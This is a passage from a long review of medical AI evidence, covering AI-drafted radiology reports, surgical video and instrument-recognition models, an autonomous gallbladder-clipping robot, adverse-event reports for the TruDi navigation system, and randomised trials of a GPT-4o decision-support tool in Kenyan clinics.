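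Several smaller studies timed the same readers under different conditions. In Singapore, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual way, then reported the same ones with the AI system after a four-week break. In another study, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays with and without AI drafts (Health Imaging, *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*). In a third, published in *Radiology* in 2026, eight readers reported 35 bedside chest X-rays while a camera tracked their eyes. They typed free text, then filled in a template, then corrected a template that AI had filled in (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*).

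*Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes a follow-up at Northwestern with 52,230 CT scans. Like the X-ray study, the follow-up compared reports written with drafts against earlier ones by the same radiologists, but so far it is a conference abstract. In a pilot described in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers reported 20 chest CT scans, half with a draft and half with a standard template. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) gives radiologists' self-reported times. For MRI, *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* timed two neuroradiologists on 30 cases.

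| Study | Images | Without drafts | With drafts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | X-rays, all body parts | 189 s | 160 s | 16% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 148 s | 121 s | 18% |
| Health Imaging | Chest X-rays | 34 s | 20 s | 42% |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Bedside chest X-rays | 88 s (free text), 37 s (empty template) | 25 s | 72%, 33% |
| Liew | Chest X-rays | 120 s | 32 s | 73% |
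| Carey | CT, mostly brain and abdomen | not given | 5.7 min less | nearly 25% |
| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT | 573 s | 435 s | 24% |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | CT | 26 min | 13 min | 50% |
| *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting* | Brain MRI (one reader) | 86 s | 56 s | 35% |

Every study found that drafting saved time. The two Northwestern studies and the randomised trial, all done in live clinical work, found savings of about 15% to 25%. The larger figures come from studies with weaker comparisons.

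In the Singapore study, all the radiologists had to use the AI system in the second session, after they had already reported the same X-rays in the first. Different programs recorded the times in the two sessions. The system also put urgent X-rays first. Liew reports that the average turnaround time fell from 876 to 82 minutes, but this measures the time from the start of the radiologist's session, not how long patients waited.

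In the study by Khoobi and colleagues, most of the time saved came from the template. Moving from free text to an empty template saved 51 seconds per X-ray, and having AI fill it in saved 12 more. For the more experienced readers, AI saved about 5 more seconds, which was not statistically significant. The readers always used the three methods in the same order on the same X-rays, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

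A study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* compares early and late use of drafts, rather than reading with and without them, so it doesn't belong in the table. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR, a model licensed only for research. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end, and the share of drafts they accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers caution that accepting more drafts did not necessarily make the final reports more accurate.

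Normal images may account for much of the time saved. In Singapore, the median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for normal X-rays and from 3 minutes to just under 2 for critical ones. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI saved time only on normal ones. However, the AI systems in both studies detect findings and do not write free text. Written drafts may help more with complicated cases, where there is more to type. In the randomised trial, the time saved on X-rays with three or more findings was 16%, almost as much as the 18% saved overall.

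Individual radiologists' results varied widely around these averages. In the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, one reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds with drafts, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015 (although that reader's median fell slightly). The trial by Bai and colleagues timed only the junior radiologists, so it doesn't show whether senior radiologists spent more or less time checking the reports.

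### What happens to missed findings

Drafts could make radiologists miss more or fewer abnormalities. A draft can mention a nodule that a tired radiologist would have overlooked. But if the draft leaves the nodule out, the radiologist has to find it without help, perhaps while spending less time on the image.

Khoobi and colleagues found signs of both effects. The four least experienced readers, two of them medical students, looked at each X-ray for an average of 28 seconds when they typed free text and 9 seconds when they corrected an AI-filled template. Even so, their agreement with a panel of six expert radiologists rose from 0.54 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The more experienced readers improved from 0.62 to 0.71 and looked at the X-ray for about the same time throughout. The AI model alone scored 0.81, so readers overrode some correct suggestions.

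With either template, the readers also focused on the regions it covered and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at anything outside the heart and lungs. The template had no field for pneumothorax or bones, and the accuracy score covered only the template's items, so missing a broken rib would not have lowered a reader's score.

Acosta and colleagues tested the effect of bad drafts by having GPT-4 write drafts from the original reports and plant one to three errors in half of them. Readers' signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, or about 8 errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29. That is too few errors to show a difference in either direction. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which would draw attention to an invented finding but not to a deleted one. Four of the seven authors work part-time for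 a company that sells radiology AI.

In the Chinese trial, five experts rated the junior radiologists' reports higher with drafts (4.36 out of 5, against 4.12), but when they compared the two reports for each patient, a majority preferred the assisted one in only 54% of cases. Radiologists with drafts also reported pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% without, a difference of about 48 patients out of 296. Bai and colleagues suggest that drafts gave the junior radiologists the confidence to turn vague impressions into firm diagnoses. Some of the extra diagnoses may be right, but the study has no CT scans or other independent evidence to check them against. If they are wrong, patients could get antibiotics they don't need. The study also left out patients whose X-rays needed comparison with earlier ones, for whom a model is prone to invent changes.

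In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one that the AI had missed in 3.1%. Liew takes the removals as a sign that radiologists stayed alert. The low rate of additions could mean that the AI rarely misses anything or that radiologists rarely look for what it missed. The latter would be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right.

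Some evidence suggests that drafts reduce missed findings. In the study of five radiologists and 758 chest X-rays, drafts raised sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) from 84.3% to 90.8%, but the corresponding author worked for the model's developer. In the *NV-Reason-CT* evaluation, the radiologists said they had missed nothing in their own review. This isn't evidence either way, because people don't know what they have overlooked. The developers acknowledge that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

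The large Northwestern studies can't rule out a modest increase in missed findings. Radiologists correct a signed report only when someone notices the error, so correction rates count few of the findings that everyone missed. The peer review was also too small to detect a modest change. Sharma and colleagues found critical errors in 3.0% of original reports and 4.6% of generated ones. A study would need about 2,200 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, and Northwestern's reviewers rated 400 in each group. Lim and colleagues checked X-ray reports against same-day CT scans, but they tested only unedited drafts. The Northwestern, Chinese and Singapore studies tested radiologists working with AI but had no such check.

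## Assistance during surgery

A surgical team needs help while the operation is going on, whereas a radiologist can spend a minute checking a draft report. In the 2023 *Nature* article, Moor and colleagues imagined surgeons who cannot find a tear in a patient's intestine and ask the model to check the last 15 minutes of video for any stretch of bowel they failed to look at. None of the studies below tested a model on the full request, but most tested part of it.

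The model has to recognise intestine even when blood, smoke or an instrument covers part of it. It also has to know which phase the operation is in, because bowel glimpsed while the surgeons were still making room to work does not count as inspected. It has to remember which stretches the camera has shown, since the question is about stretches that appear in no frame. This is difficult because the small intestine is several metres long, its loops look much alike, and a loop can slip out of the grasper so that the surgeon starts again in a different place. The model also has to understand a spoken question and answer aloud within seconds.

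### The size of the video

Fifteen minutes of surgical video sampled at one frame per second is 900 frames. If the encoder produces 256 tokens per frame, as MedGemma 1.5 does for a CT slice, the model receives 230,400 tokens. That is more than ten times the limit Google set for a whole CT study, and processing it would take about 112 times as many comparisons between tokens. A three-hour operation would produce about 2.8 million tokens.

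Every way of reducing this load loses information. If the software kept only 85 frames, as MedGemma 1.5 does with CT slices, it would keep about one every 10.6 seconds and would be more likely than not to miss a loop of bowel that was in view for 5 seconds. Averaging each frame down to 16 tokens would reduce the total to 14,400 tokens, but could erase a tear a few millimetres long.

Developers can save time without discarding frames by processing each one as it arrives and storing the results. When the surgeon asks a question, the model then has to process only the words of the question, although the stored results take up a lot of memory. The system could also keep a written log of the operation and answer from that. *SurgOnAir* (2026) presents software that could supply such a log, since it describes surgical video in real time at several levels of detail. A log is much smaller than the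 video, but, like a radiology report used for training, it contains only what was picked out at the time. It may therefore lack the details needed to answer a later question about a missing loop.

### Learning from unlabelled operations

Operating rooms produce millions of hours of video a year, very little of it labelled. Masked reconstruction, the method behind RETFound, also works on video. If the software hides the tip of a grasper in a single image, the network can only guess the tip's position from the surroundings. With a video clip, it can also use the frames before and after, so it learns how instruments move and how tissue stretches when pulled.

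SmartX Lab's *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, introduces SurgVISTA, a model trained without manual labels on about 3,650 videos with 3.55 million frames. The videos cover more than 20 procedures, including keyhole, robotic and eye surgery. SurgVISTA has one encoder and two decoders. One decoder reconstructs hidden parts of the video. The other learns to match the output of a teacher model that already interprets single surgical images well, which helps the encoder keep fine anatomical detail that reconstruction alone tends to blur.

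The team tested SurgVISTA on 13 datasets from six types of surgery. The tasks were naming the phase of the operation, naming the surgeon's action, rating the surgeon's skill, and identifying *triplets*, which are combinations of an instrument, an action and a target, such as "grasper, pull, gallbladder". SurgVISTA did better than models pretrained on ordinary pictures and videos and earlier models pretrained on surgical images. Its performance rose steadily as the team added more videos and types of surgery to the pretraining set.

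For the phase task, the team reported overall accuracy and a Jaccard score for each phase, which is intersection over union counted in video frames instead of image area. Overall accuracy can stay high even when a model misses a short phase, and short phases are often the risky ones. In a 60-minute operation with a 2-minute clipping phase, a model that never recognised clipping could still be 97% accurate, but its Jaccard score for clipping would be 0.

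Better pretraining reduces the need for labels much more for some surgical tasks than for others. *Where More Labels Stop Helping* (Maier, 2026) describes SURGE, a model that a group in Strasbourg trained on over 30 million frames covering 132 procedures. The developers froze the model, trained a simple classifier on top and varied the number of labelled videos. With one labelled video, the larger version of SURGE outlined the structures in prostate surgery with a mean intersection over union of 76.7%, and seven more videos barely changed the result. Identifying triplets (the instrument, its action and the tissue it acts on) was much harder. The model scored 20.3 out of 100 with one video and about 38 with fourteen.

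The *critical view of safety* also needed many labels. Surgeons make this check during gallbladder removal, before they clip and divide the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, to avoid injuring the bile duct. Of these tasks, it matters most to the patient, and pretraining helped with it least. The developers conclude that hospitals should spend their labelling budgets on such tasks. Maier notes that the hard tasks also have denser and more structured labels, which may explain part of the gap. SURGE also learned from one frame per second, so its training data omitted anything that happened between frames.

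### Answering questions in the operating room

A video encoder does not answer questions by itself. The systems that do are mostly vision-language models trained on surgical questions and answers.

*Specialized Foundation Models for Intelligent Operating Rooms* (Özsoy, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026) describes ORQA, a foundation model that mostly observes the room instead of the inside of the patient. Its training data come from four public datasets, recorded largely with ceiling cameras and cameras worn on the surgeon's head. It also accepts audio, three-dimensional scans of the room and data from equipment. The team turned the datasets' existing labels into questions for 23 tasks, such as counting the people in the room, estimating how far the surgeon is from the tool cart, predicting what the robot will do next and recognizing when someone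 has just broken sterility. They trained the model on one million question-and-answer pairs and tested it on 10,000.

| Model | ORQA score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| ORQA | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.215 |
| The most frequent answer every time | 0.191 |
| GPT-4o | 0.180 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.174 |

The score combines tasks with different marking rules, so 0.559 does not mean 56% of the answers were right. The general models received detailed instructions but no training on these datasets, and they did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

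ORQA also had the advantage of training on the same four datasets that supplied the test questions. To measure the effect, Özsoy and colleagues left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the model on it. ORQA still beat the general model it was built from, but its scores were only moderate until the team fine-tuned it on the omitted dataset. Some of the drop probably comes from wording, since each dataset has its own names for roles and actions and the team did not give ORQA a list of them.

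The team also tried to give ORQA a memory by supplying a running summary of who did what to whom earlier in the operation. The score rose from 0.559 to 0.562, which is within the margin of error. This is discouraging because remembering is the hardest part of the question about the intestine. However, most of the 23 tasks need little memory, and a summary of people's movements is a crude form of memory.

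Speed is less of a problem. The full model generates 98 tokens per second. The smallest of three compressed versions generates 319 and scores 0.525. A 40-token answer would take about 0.4 seconds with the full model and 0.13 with the smallest, plus the time to process the images and turn the text into speech. Both models are small enough to run inside the hospital, so video of patients and staff need not leave it.

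*SurgPub-Video* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of views inside the patient, taken from more than 3,000 videos that accompany articles in peer-reviewed clinical journals. It contains 25 million annotated frames from 11 specialities. Many other surgical datasets pair internet videos with automatic transcripts of the surgeon's commentary, which are full of errors and often unchecked by clinicians. Li and colleagues used their dataset to train SurgLLaVA-Video, a model with three billion parameters that accepts single frames or whole clips. It did better than both general and surgical vision-language models at answering questions about videos, recognising actions and triplets, and rating skill. Peer review makes the descriptions more reliable, but surgeons tend to publish operations that went well or were unusual, so the dataset probably contains fewer routine mistakes than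 a hospital's own recordings would.

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that surgical vision-language models often rely on weak contextual cues instead of the relevant part of the image. For example, a model might answer "hook" because surgeons usually use a hook at that stage of a gallbladder operation, without detecting one in the image. It would score well on routine operations but fail when the surgeon did something unexpected, which is when the surgeon is most likely to consult the model.

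At least one assistant has answered questions during real operations. In *Surgical Copilot*, Remy presents a vision-language model for robot-assisted removal of the prostate. The team annotated frames from these operations with positions, timing and depth, then used them to generate more than one million question-and-answer pairs. The model runs on a computer in the operating room and answers in real time. Its accuracy was up to 83% overall, and 77% of its answers during live surgery were correct. Remy does not report the number of operations or questions, so the margin of error for the 77% is unknown. Even if the figure is accurate, nearly one answer in four was wrong, which may be tolerable for teaching a trainee to name structures but not for telling a surgeon where to cut.

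### The instrument test

In *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026) tested one of the most basic skills on this list, naming the instruments in view. They used 67,634 frames from 66 operations in which surgeons reached the base of the skull through the nose. Ten surgeons at seven institutions in the United States, France and Spain donated the videos. Three annotators with no clinical experience labelled 31 types of tool after studying descriptions and example pictures. Reviewers had to correct fewer than 10% of the frames, which suggests that people can learn this task quickly.

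An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right tools, so "drill, suction, curette" was wrong for a frame that showed only a drill and suction. A program that always gave the most common set of tools would have been right on 13.4% of the test frames.

The team tested 19 open vision-language models, with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, by giving them a list of the 31 tools without further training. Only the largest, Qwen3-VL-235B, beat the 13.4% mark, with 14.5%. MedGemma scored 6.4%, less than the 9.8% of Gemma 3, the general model it was built from. Formatting errors also affected some of these scores. The software treated an answer as empty if it contained a tool name not on the list, and the models broke the format rules in 0.8% to 41.7% of cases.

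Fine-tuning helped a great deal. Gemma 3 27B reached 47.6% when it wrote its answers as text, and 51.1% when a layer that gives each tool a probability replaced the text output. YOLOv12-m, a network built only to locate and name objects, reached 54.7% with 26 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Gemma.

Skobelev and colleagues repeated the test on public videos of gallbladder removal and included five commercial frontier models of early 2026. They could not test those models on the neurosurgical videos because those videos are private. A wider version of *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* adds two more public datasets, one of pituitary surgery and one of robotic surgery practice. The table gives the percentage of frames with exactly the right answer.

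| Operations filmed | Types of tool | Commonest answer every time | Best general model, instruction only | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | YOLOv12-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery through the nose | 31 | 13.4 | 14.5 (Qwen3-VL-235B) | 51.1 | 54.7 |
| Gallbladder removal | 6 | 34.8 | 69.2 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| Pituitary surgery | 18 | not given | 57.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 84.8 | 82.8 |
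| Robotic surgery practice on pig tissue | 17 | 16.9 | 23.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 50.6 | 51.8 |

The small specialist model scored higher on two datasets and the large fine-tuned model on the other two, always by less than 4 points. Both beat a general model given only an instruction by a much larger margin. The study is therefore strong evidence against using a general model without surgical training, but weaker evidence that a specialist model beats a general model with that training.

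YOLOv12-m's lead in the neurosurgical comparison may be largely due to its more detailed training labels, which further weakens the case for the specialist. It learned from boxes showing where each tool was, while Gemma learned only from lists of the tools in each frame. Skobelev and colleagues also trained a small image network, ResNet-50, on the same lists as Gemma. It scored 39.6%, well ahead of every untrained model but 11.5 points behind the fine-tuned Gemma.

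The probability needed to count a tool as present also differed, at 0.5 for Gemma and 0.25 for YOLO. Gemma detected the surgical knife in just 5% of the frames that contained one, although its AUC for the knife was 0.94, about the same as YOLO's 0.95. It was good at ranking frames by how likely they were to contain a knife, but its probabilities were nearly all under the cut-off. A separate cut-off for each tool would probably have helped it.

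Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026), in *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, also found that a fine-tuned general model could perform about as well as a specialised one. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with Grounding DINO, an object-detection network, on frames from robotic prostate operations. After both had trained on 2,324 frames, Qwen2.5 missed 329 of 2,861 instruments and Grounding DINO missed 351. Qwen2.5 misnamed fewer instruments (249 against 299) but drew more badly placed boxes (140 against 56). LLaVA-1.5, one of two other general models tested, named all seven instrument types in every image before fine-tuning, whatever the image showed.

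### Why a bigger model did not fix it

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether Gemma needed more capacity to learn the task. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, increasing the size of the LoRA correction in steps from 4.7 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 98.6% on the operations used for training but stayed below 40% on the 13 operations held back for testing. (The 51.1% above comes from a longer training run.) The model had memorised its training operations without learning to recognise tools in new ones.

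They argue that the data were the bottleneck. Lighting, camera and choice of tools vary from one operation to the next, so the 47,618 training frames, which come from 53 operations, are much less varied than their number suggests. One tool, the aspirating dissector, appeared in 88 training frames and 2,319 test frames. Gemma missed it in all 2,319 when it wrote its answers as text. Those frames are 11.6% of the test set, so a model that can't recognise the tool can't score above about 88%, however large it is.

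Results on the gallbladder videos support this reading. These videos contain only six types of tool, spread more evenly across operations, so the training operations resembled the test operations more closely. The same increase in capacity raised accuracy on unseen operations from 64.7% to 85.1%.

The experiment varied the size of the correction added to one model, not the amount of data the original model learned from, so it does not show that scale never helps. Commercial models provide a partial test of the effect of more training data. Gemini 3 Flash scored 69.2% on the gallbladder videos with no surgical fine-tuning, against 6.9% for Gemma 3, but those videos are public and may have been in the training data. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that naming tools is only one skill, and that general models may have a bigger advantage in tasks that depend more on reasoning.

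In a small additional experiment, language models answered almost all questions about pituitary surgery correctly. Textbooks supply these facts, but the internet has little footage of surgical instruments in use, such as a Rhoton dissector half covered in blood. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that some general models were good at outlining structures in surgical images, but that recognising gestures, rating skill and detecting errors remained difficult.

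The obvious remedy is more labelled surgical video, which is hard to get. In Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, members of the team say surgeons are overstretched, recording is a low priority during an operation, and few people want to hand over footage of their imperfect work. Nobody has settled who should pay for the labelling either. The team prefers a general model that handles the conversation and passes tasks such as finding instruments to small specialist models, much as HetMedAgent does with heart tests.

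### Robots that take instructions in words

Some researchers also want the model to move the instruments. They usually train it by *imitation learning*. Software records the camera images and instrument movements while a surgeon operates through a robot, and a network learns to predict the surgeon's next movements from the images. Small errors compound, because each one puts the instrument somewhere slightly different from anything in the recordings, which makes the next prediction worse.

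SRT-H, a system described in *Science Robotics* in 2025, controls a surgical robot with two networks. The upper network processes the camera images and writes a short instruction in plain words, such as to grasp the gallbladder or place a clip. The lower network turns the instruction and the images into movements. If the gripper misses, the upper network can write a correction, such as to move the arm a little to the left. A surgeon can read these instructions and give different ones.

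In tests on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, a robot using SRT-H carried out the stage in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. It succeeded on all eight without human help.

These experiments are still far from surgery on patients. The tissue was dead, so it did not bleed or move with breathing, and a patient's gallbladder may be inflamed or scarred. Clipping and cutting are also only part of the operation. Eight successes are too few to establish safety, because a robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time. The acceptable failure rate is far below 30%, because clipping or cutting the bile duct by mistake can cause lifelong harm. Researchers would have to show that such a robot works in living animals, and then in people with a surgeon ready to take over, before anyone could rely on it. SRT-H is also a specialist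 system, trained for one stage of one operation, even though it uses language.

Helping a human surgeon may be a more realistic goal. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several general-purpose imitation-learning methods on suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon stitches. The researchers concluded that this is feasible. A mistake in this task, such as dropping the thread, does much less damage than cutting the wrong duct. Daniel Donoho, a neurosurgeon who worked on the instrument study, told Chicago Booth that systems with some autonomy are "coming quickly". He supports letting AI intervene during operations if researchers study it carefully, prove that it helps and keep monitoring its effects after hospitals start using it.

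### The TruDi reports

Some surgical devices already use much narrower forms of AI. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added a machine-learning algorithm to the device. Reuters investigated what happened after the change, and Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reprints its findings.

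In the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Since the change, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one reported case, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

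Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, which Acclarent denies. The cases were still going on in February 2026. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any alleged injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

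The rise from 8 reports to at least 100 is alarming, but it cannot show that AI was the cause. FDA reports are often incomplete, several can describe the same incident, and they don't include the number of operations. Reports rose from 8 in three years to at least 100 in about four, or from fewer than three a year to roughly 25. If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would have stayed about the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored.

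The AI feature only identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. An error in the displayed position of an instrument could come from this feature, the tracking equipment, or a poor match between the patient's head and the scan. To identify the source, investigators would need the device's logs from each operation, the number of operations with and without the feature, and ideally a test of the old and new software on the same cases.

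TruDi's algorithm is a specialist model that takes no open-ended requests, so these reports are not evidence about how a generalist model would behave in the operating room. But a wrong answer from a generalist assistant could mislead a surgeon in the same way, and its cause might be harder to trace because the surgeon could ask it about anything.

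## Bedside decision support, clinical notes and conversations with patients

Bedside decision support, note-taking and conversations with patients depend mostly on text and numbers. Developers have tested all three with real patients, in some cases tens of thousands.

### Projecting a patient's future

The bedside model in the 2023 proposal takes in a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and notes. To warn that the patient is about to go into shock and suggest what to do, it has to summarise the patient's current state, predict how it will change and compare treatments.

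A model trained to predict the next event in a patient's record can project the patient's future health. For an invented patient aged 58, whose record shows type 2 diabetes at 52 and high blood pressure at 55, the model might estimate yearly rates of 0.03 for chronic kidney disease, 0.02 for a heart attack and 0.15 for all other events. The total is 0.20 events a year, so the next event comes after five years on average. The chance that it is kidney disease is 0.03/0.20, or 15%.

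The software then draws a waiting time and an event at random, according to those rates. If it draws kidney disease at 61, it adds that to the record and the model recalculates the rates, perhaps raising the heart attack rate to 0.05. The software repeats this until the simulated patient dies or reaches 68. Each run gives one possible future, so the software does many. If 230 of 1,000 runs include a heart attack, the patient's estimated ten-year risk is 23%.

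Delphi-2M, the model trained on British medical histories, makes forecasts of this kind. Its test on Danish data suggests that the patterns it learned are not specific to British records. But forecasts of disease rates over years are more useful for planning check-ups than for warning ward staff that a patient will collapse within the hour.

Models that also simulate the effects of treatment are rarer. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, which requires a model to learn how a patient's state changes over time. Two of the systems they describe, CLARITY and MeWM, simulate how a disease would develop under different treatments and compare the results.

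### Why a forecast cannot choose a treatment

A drug that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients can look harmful in the records even if it helps. Suppose 1,200 patients have a serious infection, and a drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth in everyone who takes it. Doctors give it to most of the severely ill patients and to few of the others.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
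|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All patients | 260 | 68 (26%) | 940 | 65 (7%) |

Across all the records, 26% of patients who got the drug died, against 7% of those who did not. A model trained on these records without any measure of severity would accurately predict a much higher death rate after the drug. But if doctors had withheld the drug because of those predictions, about 85 of the 260 treated patients would have died instead of 68.

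If the records include severity, the model can compare patients who were equally ill, as the first two rows of the table do. But records often omit severity, because a doctor may choose a drug after noticing how grey and drowsy the patient looks and never write that down. More records of the same kind won't solve the problem, but a randomised trial does, because it assigns the drug by chance, regardless of severity.

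Moor and colleagues acknowledged that GMAI models would learn mostly from observational data and would need some ability to infer cause and effect before they could recommend treatments.

Language models that advise clinicians mostly avoid this problem because they rely on guidelines and medical literature, which draw on trials, rather than estimating treatment effects from a hospital's records. Whether their advice improves care is another causal question that also needs a trial.

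### Advice from a language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, without medical fine-tuning. The prompt contains Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own protocols and a few worked examples.

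*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and leaves every decision to the clinician. When the clinician finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, which replies in under three seconds on average. A green reply means no concern, a yellow one is a warning that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red one is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

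An earlier version, which clinicians had to open by pressing a button, shows why Penda kept that last rule. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but in 115 cases (7.8%) it included something actively harmful, and in 67 of those the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. Penda's own audit of 100 earlier cases had found no harmful advice. That result would be very unlikely if the true rate were 7.8%, so the two sets of reviewers probably judged harm differently.

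Korom and colleagues then studied the newer version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits involved AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions the study reports.

| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
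|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are large effects for a tool that costs little to run, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. Agreement between two physician raters on whether a visit contained an error was also low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

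Another weakness is that the physicians rated only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the gain may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Penda phoned patients eight days later, but only about 38% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' own reports are also a poor guide to quality. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

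Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In the first weeks, clinicians ignored so many red alerts that the tool made little difference. Penda then coached them and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

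Between April and July 2025, a trial led by other researchers tested whether patients did better with AI support. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 consenting patients, and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

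After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result reversed to favour AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but was still not significant. The reversal probably reflects differences in how many patients each group saw at each clinic. At one clinic the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

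As in the first study, the notes improved. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds that experts judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.7 times as high with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan rose by about as much. But antibiotic prescribing for fever, the treatment of high blood pressure and the care of malnourished children did not change measurably. The two groups also had similar numbers of deaths and hospital admissions (14 with AI and 17 without).

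Several factors could explain why notes improved but outcomes did not. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. If the usual failure rate were 2% and AI prevented one failure in five, a trial would need roughly 17,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before allowing for the grouping of patients by clinician. This trial had under 5,000 per group. Penda also has unusually strong quality checks, so the same tool might do more in a clinic with weaker checks.

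Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed just 19.5% in full and 57.3% in part. The experts thought the clinician's choice to follow or ignore the alert was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike in the first study, nobody coached clinicians to use the tool.

Michigan Public (2026) describes the kind of case whose benefit such a trial is too small to detect. A clinical officer named Njeri, prompted by the tool, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. One infant among thousands of patients barely changes the average outcome, and the average results so far are compatible with a modest benefit or none. The model itself costs about 4 cents per patient, less than the 15 cents per patient that the AI group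 saved on antibiotics.

### Drafting notes from conversations

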